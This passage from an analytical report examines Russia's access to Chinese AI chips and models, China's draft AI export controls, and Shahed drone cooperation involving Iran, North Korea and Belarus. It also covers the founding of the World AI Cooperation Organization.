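Some Chinese accelerators have reached Russian engineers. T1, a large Russian IT group, tested more than 20 AI models on alternatives to Nvidia's hardware in 2026. According to CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026), T1 concluded that companies could combine Nvidia and Chinese accelerators to add capacity during the shortage. In some cases, matching the hardware to the task cut the cost of running a model by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

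These are T1's own results, and the company has an interest in selling its expertise. The tests also concern running models, which is easier to move to new hardware than training them. When a large model is trained, thousands of accelerators must exchange data continuously for weeks, so a small fault in the software stack can interrupt the whole run. The tests do suggest that Russian companies could use Chinese accelerators for everyday work if they could buy enough.

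T1 recommends a mixed system, in which a company keeps its Nvidia cards and adds Chinese ones. Maintaining two software stacks is expensive, but the company doesn't have to rely on one supplier. Nvidia cards still made up most of the Russian market in 2025, so few firms can afford to abandon them anyway. In November 2026 CNews was advertising a 3 December meeting about Chinese accelerators, so many Russian buyers were apparently still deciding what to choose.

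Chinese models are much easier to get than Chinese chips. Developers such as Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models, and anyone can download them. The Russian bank T-Bank built its T-Pro 2.0 model on Alibaba's Qwen3, and the internet company Yandex used the weights of an earlier Qwen model as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. This saved each company much of the cost of training a model from scratch.

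Russia benefits from being able to download Alibaba's models, but anyone can download them, and doing so requires no joint work by Russian and Chinese engineers. The models also give China less leverage than chip sales do, because Alibaba can stop publishing new ones but can't take back those that Russian companies have already downloaded.

### Counting joint research

Joint papers are one sign of how much Chinese and Russian engineers work together. *Headline or Trend Line?* (2021), a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that the number of Chinese–Russian papers on AI had risen since 2016 but was still lower than the number each country produced with the United States. CSET concluded that officials described a closer partnership than existed in research.

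That count is mainly useful as a baseline because it predates the invasion of Ukraine and the October 2022 chip controls. It shows that cooperation was already growing before either event, so some further growth after 2022 would not be surprising.

In later counts of co-authored papers, China's share of Russia's collaborations could rise mainly because Russian researchers lost American partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they wrote 100 papers with Americans and 50 with Chinese colleagues in 2019, and 30 with Americans and 60 with Chinese colleagues in 2025. China's share of these papers would double from one-third to two-thirds, but Russian and Chinese researchers would have written only ten more papers together in 2025 than in 2019. Judging whether cooperation has deepened requires the number of Chinese–Russian papers as well as the share, and preferably some idea of their subjects.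 A paper with one Russian and nine Chinese authors may involve very little work in Russia.

### What C4ADS found in the arms industry

The two countries work together more closely on weapons. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Maggard 2026), a C4ADS study published in October, examines their cooperation on advanced conventional weapons, meaning non-nuclear weapons with high precision, range or destructive power. The study uses Russian trade records to trace Russian shipments to China that may have transferred technology, along with public material from companies and state media, and academic papers with authors from both countries. For example, it compares two drones launched from rocket artillery using a 2012 presentation by the Russian firm Splav and a 2025 Chinese news report on a Norinco weapon.

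Maggard uses this evidence to build 13 case studies of near-, medium- and long-term cooperation. In the near-term cases, Russian companies turn to Chinese ones for components, manufacturing skills and intellectual property to meet the immediate needs of Russia's war. These cases include Tramplin, Element, and firms that deal in machine tools and cutting instruments.

In the medium term, state-owned arms companies share designs and test results. The five medium-term cases involve submarines, command systems for airborne troops, launchers for drone swarms and aerospace testing. Joint research lets the companies check existing designs and avoid some expensive trial and error. In the long term, specialists linked to China's state arms companies have academic contacts with staff or students at Russian universities that serve the defence industry. The two long-term cases follow individual researchers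 who work on automating unmanned vehicles and aircraft, which is the closest the study comes to AI.

The medium-term cases look most like joint production. Russia contributes engineering and scientific knowledge inherited from the Soviet Union, and China contributes industrial scale, advanced manufacturing and money. Russia has much less to offer in the two chip cases, Tramplin and Element. Both fall under the near-term form, in which Russian firms look to China for help, and neither supplies AI accelerators.

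The method is better at finding cooperation than at measuring it. A shipment record can show that a Russian institute sent test equipment to a Chinese company, but it usually can't show what the company learned. Two weapons may be similar because their designers shared plans, because one side copied the other, or because both solved the same problem in the same way. And because the study's cases were chosen for evidence of cooperation, they can't show how many Chinese arms companies have refused to work with Russia.

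Maggard finds, however, that China appears to restrict cooperation that doesn't serve its own technological ambitions, and that it needs Western markets, capital and technology more than it needs Russia. The Chinese supplier in the earlier example faced the same trade-off. Maggard recommends a form of wedge strategy, in which the United States deals with Beijing and Moscow separately to make their exchanges harder.

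### From refusing Loongson chips to licensing the design

Although China had declared a friendship with "no limits" with Russia, it hasn't always let Russia have even ordinary processors. In December 2022, ten months after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the Chinese government had barred the export of Loongson processors to Russia and other countries because China's own arms industry used the technology. These processors were well behind the best from Intel and AMD.

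By 2026 Tramplin was selling a processor that used a Loongson design, so China had evidently become more willing to share the design. American policy may have contributed, because the United States put Loongson on the Entity List in March 2023. The listing cut the company off from many American goods, so it had less to lose by dealing with Russia.

But there are other explanations. The Chinese government had military reasons for its reported ban, and being on an American list wouldn't remove them. Loongson has also developed newer processors, and governments tend to relax controls on technology as it ages. Or Chinese officials may have decided that a Russian customer was worth more than the secrecy. The timing is consistent with exclusion having had an effect, but one case with several plausible causes can't establish that it did.

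Rising prices also hold Russian buyers back. The memory shortage of 2026 pushed the price of even the older Ascend 910C from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 in September, according to CNews, and Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices too. Chinese customers face the same increases, so they aren't aimed at Russia. But they make it more costly for China to favour a Russian buyer, because each chip would sell for more at home.

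### China's draft export controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

The prohibited AI technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Other leading models could go on the restricted list. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that this could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns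 in training) or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The draft also lists designs for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips as restricted technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A 2.5-dimensional chip has several pieces of silicon side by side on a common base, while a 3-dimensional chip stacks them. Modern accelerators generally use one of these arrangements.

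However, the controls apply to technology and generally not to the products that companies make with it, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains. A Russian customer would face quite different rules depending on what it wanted:

| What a Russian customer might want | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Generally outside the controls |
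| Use of a model through a website, an app or another program | Outside the controls on models |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| A restricted model installed on the customer's own servers | Possible need for a licence |
| Designs for modern AI chips | Licence needed for 2.5- and 3-dimensional designs |
| Joint research using resources outside China | Possible automatic licence |
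| Core technology of models trained on sensitive national data | Prohibited |

Under these rules, Sberbank could still buy Ascend cards if Huawei was willing to sell them, and T-Bank could keep using the Qwen models that Alibaba has already published. But a Russian company that wanted to do with the Ascend what Tramplin did with Loongson's processor would probably need a licence, because it would be asking for the design of an AI chip. The draft would allow sales but restrict transfers that might one day let Russia make its own accelerators.

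The rule on installing models matters most to Russian users with confidential data. A shop can send its customers' questions to a model in China without much worry, but a Russian ministry or arms factory would want to keep its data on its own machines, where the Chinese provider couldn't read them or cut off the service. CNews told its Russian readers in October that Beijing wants to let foreigners use Chinese AI through clouds and websites while restricting exports of the technology. That would give Chinese companies, and potentially their government, the power over a network's centre that Farrell and Newman describe.

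China may restrict even website access to its models. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Such a limit would affect Russian customers unless China exempted them.

The commerce ministry says that the draft targets no particular country and that the ministry has regularly adjusted the catalogue since 2001. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry wants to prevent misuse, including the use of AI to write malicious code that attacks infrastructure. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the catalogue can also stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.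 He was responding to countries that restrict China's research while pressing it to transfer technology, a description that does not really fit Russia.

Russia may therefore be a bystander in a dispute between China and the West. But a government trying to build a technology bloc would have good reason to exempt its closest partner openly, and the published accounts of the draft mention no such exemption. On 20 October the Russian newspaper Vedomosti asked in a headline whether China would share AI technology with Russia at all.

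Whether China's export controls favour Russia in practice will depend on how Chinese officials decide licence applications. They could approve Russian applications and reject American ones without changing the catalogue of controlled items, just as Washington can change how it treats applications for exports to China. The controls would also give Beijing a new way to put pressure on Moscow, since officials could later refuse licences of the kind they had granted.

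The draft doesn't appear to have become law yet. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way.

### The October meeting of the two governments

Five days after China published the draft, Premier Li Qiang met Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin in St Petersburg for the 31st regular meeting of the two heads of government. They agreed to promote new areas of growth, including AI, biotechnology and the digital economy, and signed a joint communiqué. The two sides also agreed on a range of cooperation documents.

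China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) describes no specific AI or chip project. It quotes a Chinese foreign ministry list of key areas that includes energy, aerospace and finance but not AI. The joint committees that reported to the two leaders deal with investment, energy, cultural exchange, preparations for the leaders' meetings, and links between China's Northeast and Russia's Far East. None specialises in technology, although their members may well discuss it.

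General trade between China and Russia passed $185 billion in the first eight months of 2026, 28.4 percent more than a year earlier. Since the two countries can trade on that scale, sanctions and payment problems alone don't explain why they have achieved so little together in AI hardware. The shortage of accelerators and China's reluctance to share its best technology probably explain more.

### Joint production or a customer relationship?

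In AI, Russia is mostly a customer of China, and it is often still waiting for what it ordered. China supplies the chip designs, the accelerators and the published models, and Russian firms adapt or test them. There is almost no evidence that Chinese AI companies rely on Russian engineers or factories. If Russia stopped buying, Huawei would lose some possible future orders and would probably sell the same chips to ByteDance.

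Chinese caution isn't the only reason for this. China works more closely with Russia on submarines and aerospace because Russia has knowledge in those fields that China wants. Russia also has good mathematicians and programmers, so joint work on AI software would be more natural than joint chip production. Sberbank's planned research with Chinese scientists could lead to such work, and the draft catalogue would simplify licences for some of it by covering joint research abroad. But such research can stay secret for years, especially if it has military uses, so outsiders may be underestimating it.

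The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says China and Russia increasingly coordinate on technology, diplomacy and military affairs. It also says that trade in yuan and new payment channels have made Russia less isolated but more dependent on China. The projects in chips and AI fit this pattern of reduced isolation and greater dependence better than they fit the description of increasing coordination.

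Russia apparently wants more than this. Maggard told Tom's Hardware that Moscow would prefer, and probably intends, to "build a parallel technology bloc with Beijing". Sberbank's investment in Element and work on its own chip suggest that it doesn't want to rely entirely on Chinese suppliers, but these projects are still too small to give it much bargaining power.

A shipment to Russia of several thousand Ascend cards at the ordinary Chinese price, without the premium Russia pays for other sensitive goods, would be good evidence that the relationship was changing. A licence for Russian engineers to help design a future Ascend chip would be better evidence, because China would be sharing some of the knowledge that the draft catalogue is meant to protect, and Huawei would have a reason to care whether its Russian partner stayed.

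## What do Iran, North Korea and Belarus gain from the cooperation?

Iran, North Korea and Belarus have smaller technology industries than Russia, so Chinese chipmakers have even less reason to favour them. Since 2022 Russia has been their most active technology partner, because it needed weapons for its war in Ukraine and could offer money, equipment and knowledge in return. Most of the resulting trade is military. Several of the agreements include AI, but there is little evidence that these states have supplied much of it to one another.

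### Iran's agreements with Russia and China

In January 2025 Putin and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a strategic partnership treaty. According to DW, it covers military affairs, nuclear energy, advanced technology and financial cooperation to counter sanctions. CADE's *Iran and Russia sign comprehensive cooperation agreement* adds that both governments promised to cooperate on information security and to support state sovereignty over the internet.

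Russia's treaty with Iran has no mutual-defence clause. Russia promises only not to help a state that attacks Iran. By contrast, Russia's June 2024 treaty with North Korea commits each side to give the other military help if attacked.

An agreement covering AI followed in December 2025, when a joint working group met in Moscow. According to TASS's *Iran, Russia sign agreement on cooperation in AI* (2025), two deputy ministers signed it, and it also covers cybersecurity, smart government, the digital economy and blockchain. That list doesn't include chips or data centres. *Iran and Russia strike deals on ICT cooperation* (Baghishov, 2025) counts 25 documents from the meeting, mostly on AI and cybersecurity. Iran's deputy minister then urged companies on both sides to carry out what they had signed, according to Iran News Daily's *Top Iranian and Russian Tech Firms Sign Five Cooperation Agreements*.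 A year later there was no public sign of an AI system resulting from these documents, although the war that began in February 2026 would have delayed almost any civilian project.

Universities may be a more useful channel. RFE/RL's *From Russia With Expertise* reports that the number of Iranians studying in Russia has jumped during the war in Ukraine. Many work on projects with military applications, including drones and AI, and some join bodies linked to Iran's armed forces when they go home. Skills such as training a vision model can't be seized at customs as hardware can, and graduates can use them for decades.

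China and Iran signed a 25-year cooperation programme in March 2021 but have not published the text. Chinese companies had been selling Iran surveillance technology long before that. In 2010 the telecoms company ZTE agreed to supply Iran's main phone operator with a system that could monitor calls and internet traffic. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. In 2018 the United States cut ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking the terms of its settlement, and the company stopped most of its operations until the United States lifted the ban. Tiandy, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, went on the US Entity List in December 2022, partly over its dealings with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Other Chinese firms with Western suppliers can see from ZTE's experience that they might lose those suppliers if they take Iranian contracts.

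### How Russia learned to make Iran's drones

The strongest example of joint production between sanctioned states is the Shahed-136, a cheap attack drone that flies into its target and explodes. Iran began sending these drones to Russia in August 2022. It then helped Russia build a factory for them at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres from the Ukrainian border.

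The contract was worth about $1.75 billion and worked much like a franchise. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024), Alabuga received about 600 disassembled drones, training, the technology, much of the production equipment and a first set of components.

Russia was to take over drone production in stages. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) describes a plan for about 6,000 drones by August 2025. About 600 would come from Iran, about 1,300 would have airframes made at Alabuga, and about 4,000 would have both airframes and major components made there.

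The factory was soon ahead of schedule. It had supplied an estimated 4,500 drones by April 2024, according to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*. By 2025 Ukrainian intelligence put output at more than 5,500 a month, nearly as many as the contract had planned for the whole period. NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed 136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise* reports that the cost per drone fell from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000.

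These figures come from Russia's enemy, but satellite images also point to very fast growth. Bermudez and colleagues counted two buildings under construction in late 2021 and up to 116 by early 2026, but noted that images can't confirm how many drones a factory makes. Russia has also moved beyond the original design. In August 2026 it was making about 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month, according to *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026).

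In August 2025 CNN reported an estimate that 90 percent of the stages of Shahed drone production took place in Russia. A factory can do nearly all the assembly itself and still import every chip, so this doesn't mean that 90 percent of the parts were Russian. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Russia couldn't keep up its pace without Chinese components (Ukrinform, *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*). Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* found that the Russian factory at Alabuga had also imported a Chinese production line for drone hulls and Chinese equipment for making the Nasir, a navigation unit designed in Iran.

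The drones have needed Western chips too. When Ukrainian intelligence took apart an Iranian-made Shahed in 2022, 40 of the 52 components it examined appeared to come from American companies. A later Russian version carried an AI computing platform, a camera, a radio link and Iranian anti-jamming technology, according to Straight Arrow News' *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran*. In 2025 Ukrainian officials identified the AI computer in one such drone as a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module made for robots. Sanctioned states that build a weapon together can therefore still depend on resellers for its most advanced parts.

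### What Iran got for the design

Russia paid Iran partly in gold for Shahed drones. It transferred at least 1.8 tonnes of gold bars, worth about $104 million, according to *Russia paid part of Iranian "Shaheds" in gold bars*, which cites C4ADS's *Airborne Axis* (2025). This was about 6 percent of the contract's value. *Airborne Axis* draws on leaked files from Sahara Thunder, the Iranian company that led the work with Alabuga.

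Iran was reportedly unhappy with the rest of the bargain. A Western intelligence source told CNN that production in Russia had sidelined Iran, and that Iran was complaining that Russia had missed payments and blocked a transfer of aviation technology. One anonymous source from a hostile government is thin evidence, but the complaint is plausible. Iran had the most bargaining power in 2022, when Russia needed drones it couldn't make. Once Alabuga's engineers knew how to build a Shahed, Iran could no longer threaten to cut off the supply. A Chinese chip designer would face the same risk if it taught Russian engineers to make an Ascend. That is a good reason for China's draft export controls to treat designs more strictly than finished chips.

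Knowledge also passed in both directions. According to Sherman (2026), in *Analyzing Iranian-Russian UAV Touchpoints and Innovation*, Russian officials trained in Iran in 2022, and Iranian instructors reportedly went to occupied Crimea, where they could also see how their drones performed. Sherman looked for links between Iran and Rubicon, a Russian military drone centre that has recently put more work into AI. The best evidence was indirect. A defence official who appears to be affiliated with Rubicon had taken part in negotiations with Iran.

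Russia later sent improved drones back to Iran, according to American and European officials. They told AP in March 2026 that a shipment included upgraded versions of the Iranian-designed Shahed, although they didn't know how many. The Kremlin denied it. Six months later, The Jerusalem Post's *New Russia-developed drones requested by Tehran during war with Israel, US* reported that Iran had asked for newer models of the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed.

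### Russian and Chinese help in Iran's wars

The wars of 2025 and 2026 tested whether Russia and China would make sacrifices to help a partner. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Russia did little, and a European official told AP that the Iranians felt "deeply disappointed". Early in 2026 Iran signed a three-way strategic pact with Russia and China which, according to Al Majalla's *China and Russia's calculated backing of Iran*, offered no security guarantees. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, neither partner intervened militarily.

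They did send equipment. The fullest account is by Giustozzi, in *Axis of convenience*, who relies heavily on sources in the Iranian military:

| What Iran wanted | Supplier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Verba shoulder-fired air defence | Russia | About 50 launchers delivered just before the war, ahead of schedule |
| BeiDou satellite navigation, to replace GPS | China | Supplied |
| CM-302 anti-ship missiles | China | First batch in mid-April, after China agreed to speed up delivery |
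| Drone electronics, including the Kometa-M anti-jamming system | Russia | Technology refused until mid-June, then supplied |
| Direct use of a military satellite | China | Lent in the summer |
| S-400 and HQ-9C long-range air defence | Russia and China | Requested, with no reported delivery |
| Su-35 fighters | Russia | First 20 ready, but Iran postponed delivery for fear of losing them on the ground |

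As far as Giustozzi could establish, the military equipment and technology were sold rather than given, and at first the sales mostly fulfilled existing contracts. This is close to what Early's work on sanctions busting would predict.

Accounts differ on who supplied the satellite intelligence. Giustozzi's Iranian sources credit China. The Middle East Institute's *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (2026) credits Russia and cites the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who confirmed that Russia was aiding Iran. Both countries could have helped. In July, The New Arab's *Are Russia and China helping Iran's military campaign?* (2026) still described the evidence as disputed. Russia's reported refusal to share drone technology before June is easier to reconcile with the March shipment, because Russia could have sent a few finished drones without explaining how to make them.

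Some of Russia's help to Iran was only proposed. A Russian document proposed giving Iran 5,000 drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't stop, and training people to use them, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026). The Middle East Institute says Russia has delivered components for such drones, which is much less than the document proposed. *Russia pledges support to Iran amid war with US* (Powers, 2026) reported that by September Putin was openly telling Pezeshkian that Russia was supplying "necessary goods".

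Much of this trade probably crosses the Caspian Sea, which Western navies can't enter. But outsiders rarely know what the ships carry, as Raufoglu points out in *Is Putin's 'Caspian Express' A New Lifeline Between Russia And Iran?* (2026). In November the US military said it would block Iran's Caspian route, and Russia said the plan violated international law, according to Euronews' *Russia and Iran criticise US Caspian task force* (2026).

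Helping Iran left Russia with fewer drones to fire at Ukraine. However, Giustozzi mentions media reports that in March Putin offered to stop supporting Iran if the United States stopped giving Ukraine intelligence for its strikes, and that Trump showed little interest. If those reports are right, Russia was willing to bargain away its support for Iran within weeks of the attack. China's satellite loan is probably better evidence of commitment, because Giustozzi knows of no earlier case. The loan also left Iran reliant on China for both navigation and targeting.

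### North Korea's papers, shells and soldiers

North Korean scientists have worked with Chinese colleagues for years. NPR's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018) described an analysis of 1,304 joint papers between North Korean and foreign researchers, 913 of them with Chinese scientists. About half the papers could have had some military application, but the analysts thought only about 100 needed a close look.

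AI is a small part of this work. In *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), written for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim found that China took part in roughly 70 publications, only some of them directly about AI. Forty-five universities and institutes had co-authored papers with North Koreans, including several in China near the North Korean border. One American and one South Korean university had each contributed to an AI paper, so some of these contacts had nothing to do with a bloc. 38 North notes that a 2016 UN resolution prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. China voted for the resolution, but its universities don't seem to have applied it very strictly.

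The papers cover subjects such as Covid-19, reactor safety and wargaming. They show that North Koreans are learning AI methods, but not that they have the hardware to use them on a large scale. Kim thinks sanctions may have hindered the country's attempts to obtain that hardware, according to The Star's *North Korea's AI development raises concerns* (2024). North Korean hackers also use generative AI to find targets, according to South Korean intelligence cited in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, and they can do this with a chatbot that someone else built and runs.

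Russia has given North Korea much more than China's universities have, but in other fields. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 states that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, reported in May 2025 that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery shells and rockets in 2024, at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000 troops. In return, North Korea received air defence and electronic warfare equipment, oil, and battlefield data that helped make its missiles more accurate. Russia also used its Security Council veto in March 2024 to end the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

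The June 2024 treaty between Russia and North Korea promises cooperation in science and technology, including AI. There is no public evidence that Russia has sent North Korea any AI accelerators under the treaty, and Russia's own data centres are short of them.

North Korea may also learn from Alabuga. Bermudez and colleagues cite reports that the country has supported the factory's growth with up to 12,000 workers and engineers. But that number comes from a Ukrainian intelligence post about a Russian plan to bring them in, and nobody has publicly established how many arrived or what they do. The researchers think it more likely than not that North Korean drone designers have at least visited the site. If they have, a design that Iran sold to Russia may be reaching a third sanctioned state, probably without any payment to Iran.

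### Belarusian chips and a joint chipmaking machine

Belarus makes its own chips at Integral, a state company in Minsk. Integral can print features of 180 to 250 nanometres, which was good technology in the late 1990s, according to iSANS's *Military industry is the optimal path for Belarusian microelectronics*. Nobody could build a modern AI accelerator with this technology, but missiles can use much older chips. In The Moscow Times' *Deadly Chips* (2026), an anonymous Ukrainian serviceman who examines missile electronics said Integral had made half the chips in the Kh-101 and Iskander missiles.

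In return Belarus gets orders and investment. Pozirk's *EU sanctions Belarus' chip maker Intehrał* reports that, according to the EU's sanctions listing, Russia has invested $350 million in the chip maker Integral. But the company still depends on the West. It uses Western equipment, according to its own catalogue, and The Moscow Times explains that this equipment can't run without Western materials and components, which sanctions prohibit.

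Belarus and Russia are also making chipmaking tools. In July 2026 the Russian prime minister praised their joint development of a machine for making microchips, according to FDD's *Belarus Highlights Contribution to Russia's Defense Industrial Base* (2026). This was probably the lithography machine that the Belarusian company Planar and a Russian centre in Zelenograd announced in March 2025, or a successor to it. The 2025 machine prints features of 350 nanometres, which was close to the most advanced level in the mid-1990s.

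The lithography machine is in one respect better evidence of a technology bloc than the Shahed drone, because the excluding coalition withholds such machines and two excluded states built this one without China. But it is about thirty years behind the state of the art, and Russia would need a much better machine even to meet its plan for 65-nanometre chips by 2030.

In 2025 and 2026 the United States lifted restrictions on some Belarusian potash and financial companies as part of a deal to free prisoners. FDD, a Washington think tank that wants more pressure on Belarus, says the country is still becoming more integrated into Russia's defence industry. This is unsurprising, since the deal was about prisoners and potash sales can't replace Russian orders for chips.

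### Dealings without China or Russia

Since 2022, Russia has exchanged a great deal of technology with each of Iran, North Korea and Belarus, but those three have exchanged much less with one another. Iran and North Korea have the longest history of cooperation among the three, as Iran based its Shahab-3 missile on a North Korean design in the 1990s. JINSA's *The Axis Behind Iran* lists North Korea with China and Russia as states that have helped Iran's weapons programmes for decades. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, signed a broad cooperation plan in Tehran in March 2023. There is no good public evidence of AI projects between any two of these three countries.

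This is partly because the smaller states have little to offer each other. Iran needs accelerators and modern electronics, which Belarus and North Korea can't make. All three can get more from Russia, which has combat experience and a large arms industry, or from China, which makes the components. Iran has signed the agreement that founded WAICO, but membership doesn't supply it with chips.

None of the known exchanges involves large-scale AI computing. The AI hardware in the drones is a small module that runs an already trained model, and thousands of these modules in separate drones couldn't train a large model together. There is also no publicly confirmed large sale of Chinese accelerators to Iran, North Korea or Belarus. A Chinese cloud company could instead rent them time on machines in China, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

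## Have these states formed shared AI standards and institutions?

China, Russia, Belarus and Iran have signed the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. This is the closest these states have come to writing AI rules together. But more than 30 other countries signed it too, and nothing public suggests that it requires members to buy the same chips or use the same software.

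### From a proposal to a treaty

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan to export American AI to allies. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry official as saying that the body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join.

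The proposal didn't get formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China tried again in 2026, and representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

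Iran signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists seven other countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. In November China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, Yicai reported. The 29 and the eight later signatories add up to 37, so the 29 probably didn't include China.

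By the time of the signing, China was putting less emphasis on guidelines. Xinhua reported that WAICO's priority would be to help developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It would also match countries that need AI products with suppliers, and support the UN's role in governing AI. President Xi Jinping promised that China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, and offered developing countries training programmes and cooperation centres.

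This offer is attractive to a country like Ethiopia, whose government described joining as a way to strengthen its digital partnerships (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). The offer is less useful to Russia, which has plenty of trained programmers but lacks accelerators. The matching service could in principle help a Russian buyer find a Chinese seller, but Sberbank does not need it to find Huawei.

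*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among post-Soviet states, lists three main functions for WAICO: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source software. All three could help build a technology bloc if the members put enough work into them.

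### What members have agreed to do

The agreement sets up only two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat, according to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026). It therefore has no court or inspectorate of its own to deal with a member that ignores a decision. The Council's annual plenary session elects a chairperson, but the agreement doesn't define that person's powers.

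The Council can hold a valid vote only when two-thirds of the member states are present. It seeks consensus first, and if every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Magliveras thinks these rules may cause problems in WAICO's early stages.

If all 38 founders become full members, the Council's quorum will be 26. If exactly 26 members vote, 18 votes would pass a decision and nine would block it. China, Russia, Belarus and Iran have four votes between them, too few to pass or block a decision on their own. China will have much more influence than its single vote gives it, because it hosts the organisation and offers most of the benefits, but it still has to make proposals that Brazil and Indonesia can accept.

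WAICO was still being set up in November. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia followed within two weeks, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, the Russian state news service reported (*Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, Vesti, 2026). No other ratification was publicly known by early December.

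Under Russian law, parliament must ratify a treaty on joining an international organisation if the treaty makes that organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. Mishustin's government accepted the WAICO treaty by decree instead, so if it followed the law, it doesn't think WAICO's decisions can legally bind Russia.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reported that joining WAICO wouldn't affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. A government could therefore join and keep buying from Nvidia. These easy terms help explain why so many countries signed within a few weeks, but they also make signing weak evidence of loyalty to China.

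### How many members does the United States exclude?

The table sorts 24 of the 38 founders by how the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips to them. It uses the American country lists as they stood in 2025 and the rule of 19 November 2026.

| American treatment | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Under a US arms embargo, so the limits on renting chips abroad apply too | China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela, Sudan | 7 |
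| Licence needed for advanced chips since 2023, on other security grounds | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Vietnam, Georgia, Pakistan | 8 |
| Licence needed since November 2026 because of the risk of diversion | Brazil, Indonesia | 2 |
| No such country-wide requirement | Serbia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Brunei, Togo, Tanzania, Dominica | 7 |

A few placements in the table are debatable. Washington has eased its sanctions on Venezuela since American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Ethiopia might belong in the first row, because the State Department restricted arms sales to it in 2021. Most of the other 14 founders are African or Asian, and some may also be under an arms embargo. There is no public sign that North Korea has joined.

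Seventeen of the 24 countries need an American licence for advanced chips, but a country that needs a licence is not necessarily excluded. Kazakhstan opened a supercomputer with Nvidia's H200 chips in July 2025, while Iran has no realistic chance of buying such a machine legally. If exclusion means being denied the chips, it applies to at most seven of these countries, and to China only in part.

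WAICO is therefore too broad to be a bloc of excluded states. Most of its members can still deal with American suppliers, and many would presumably object if Russia or Iran tried to use it to evade sanctions. The organisation's close association with the UN also makes such evasion harder, at least in public.

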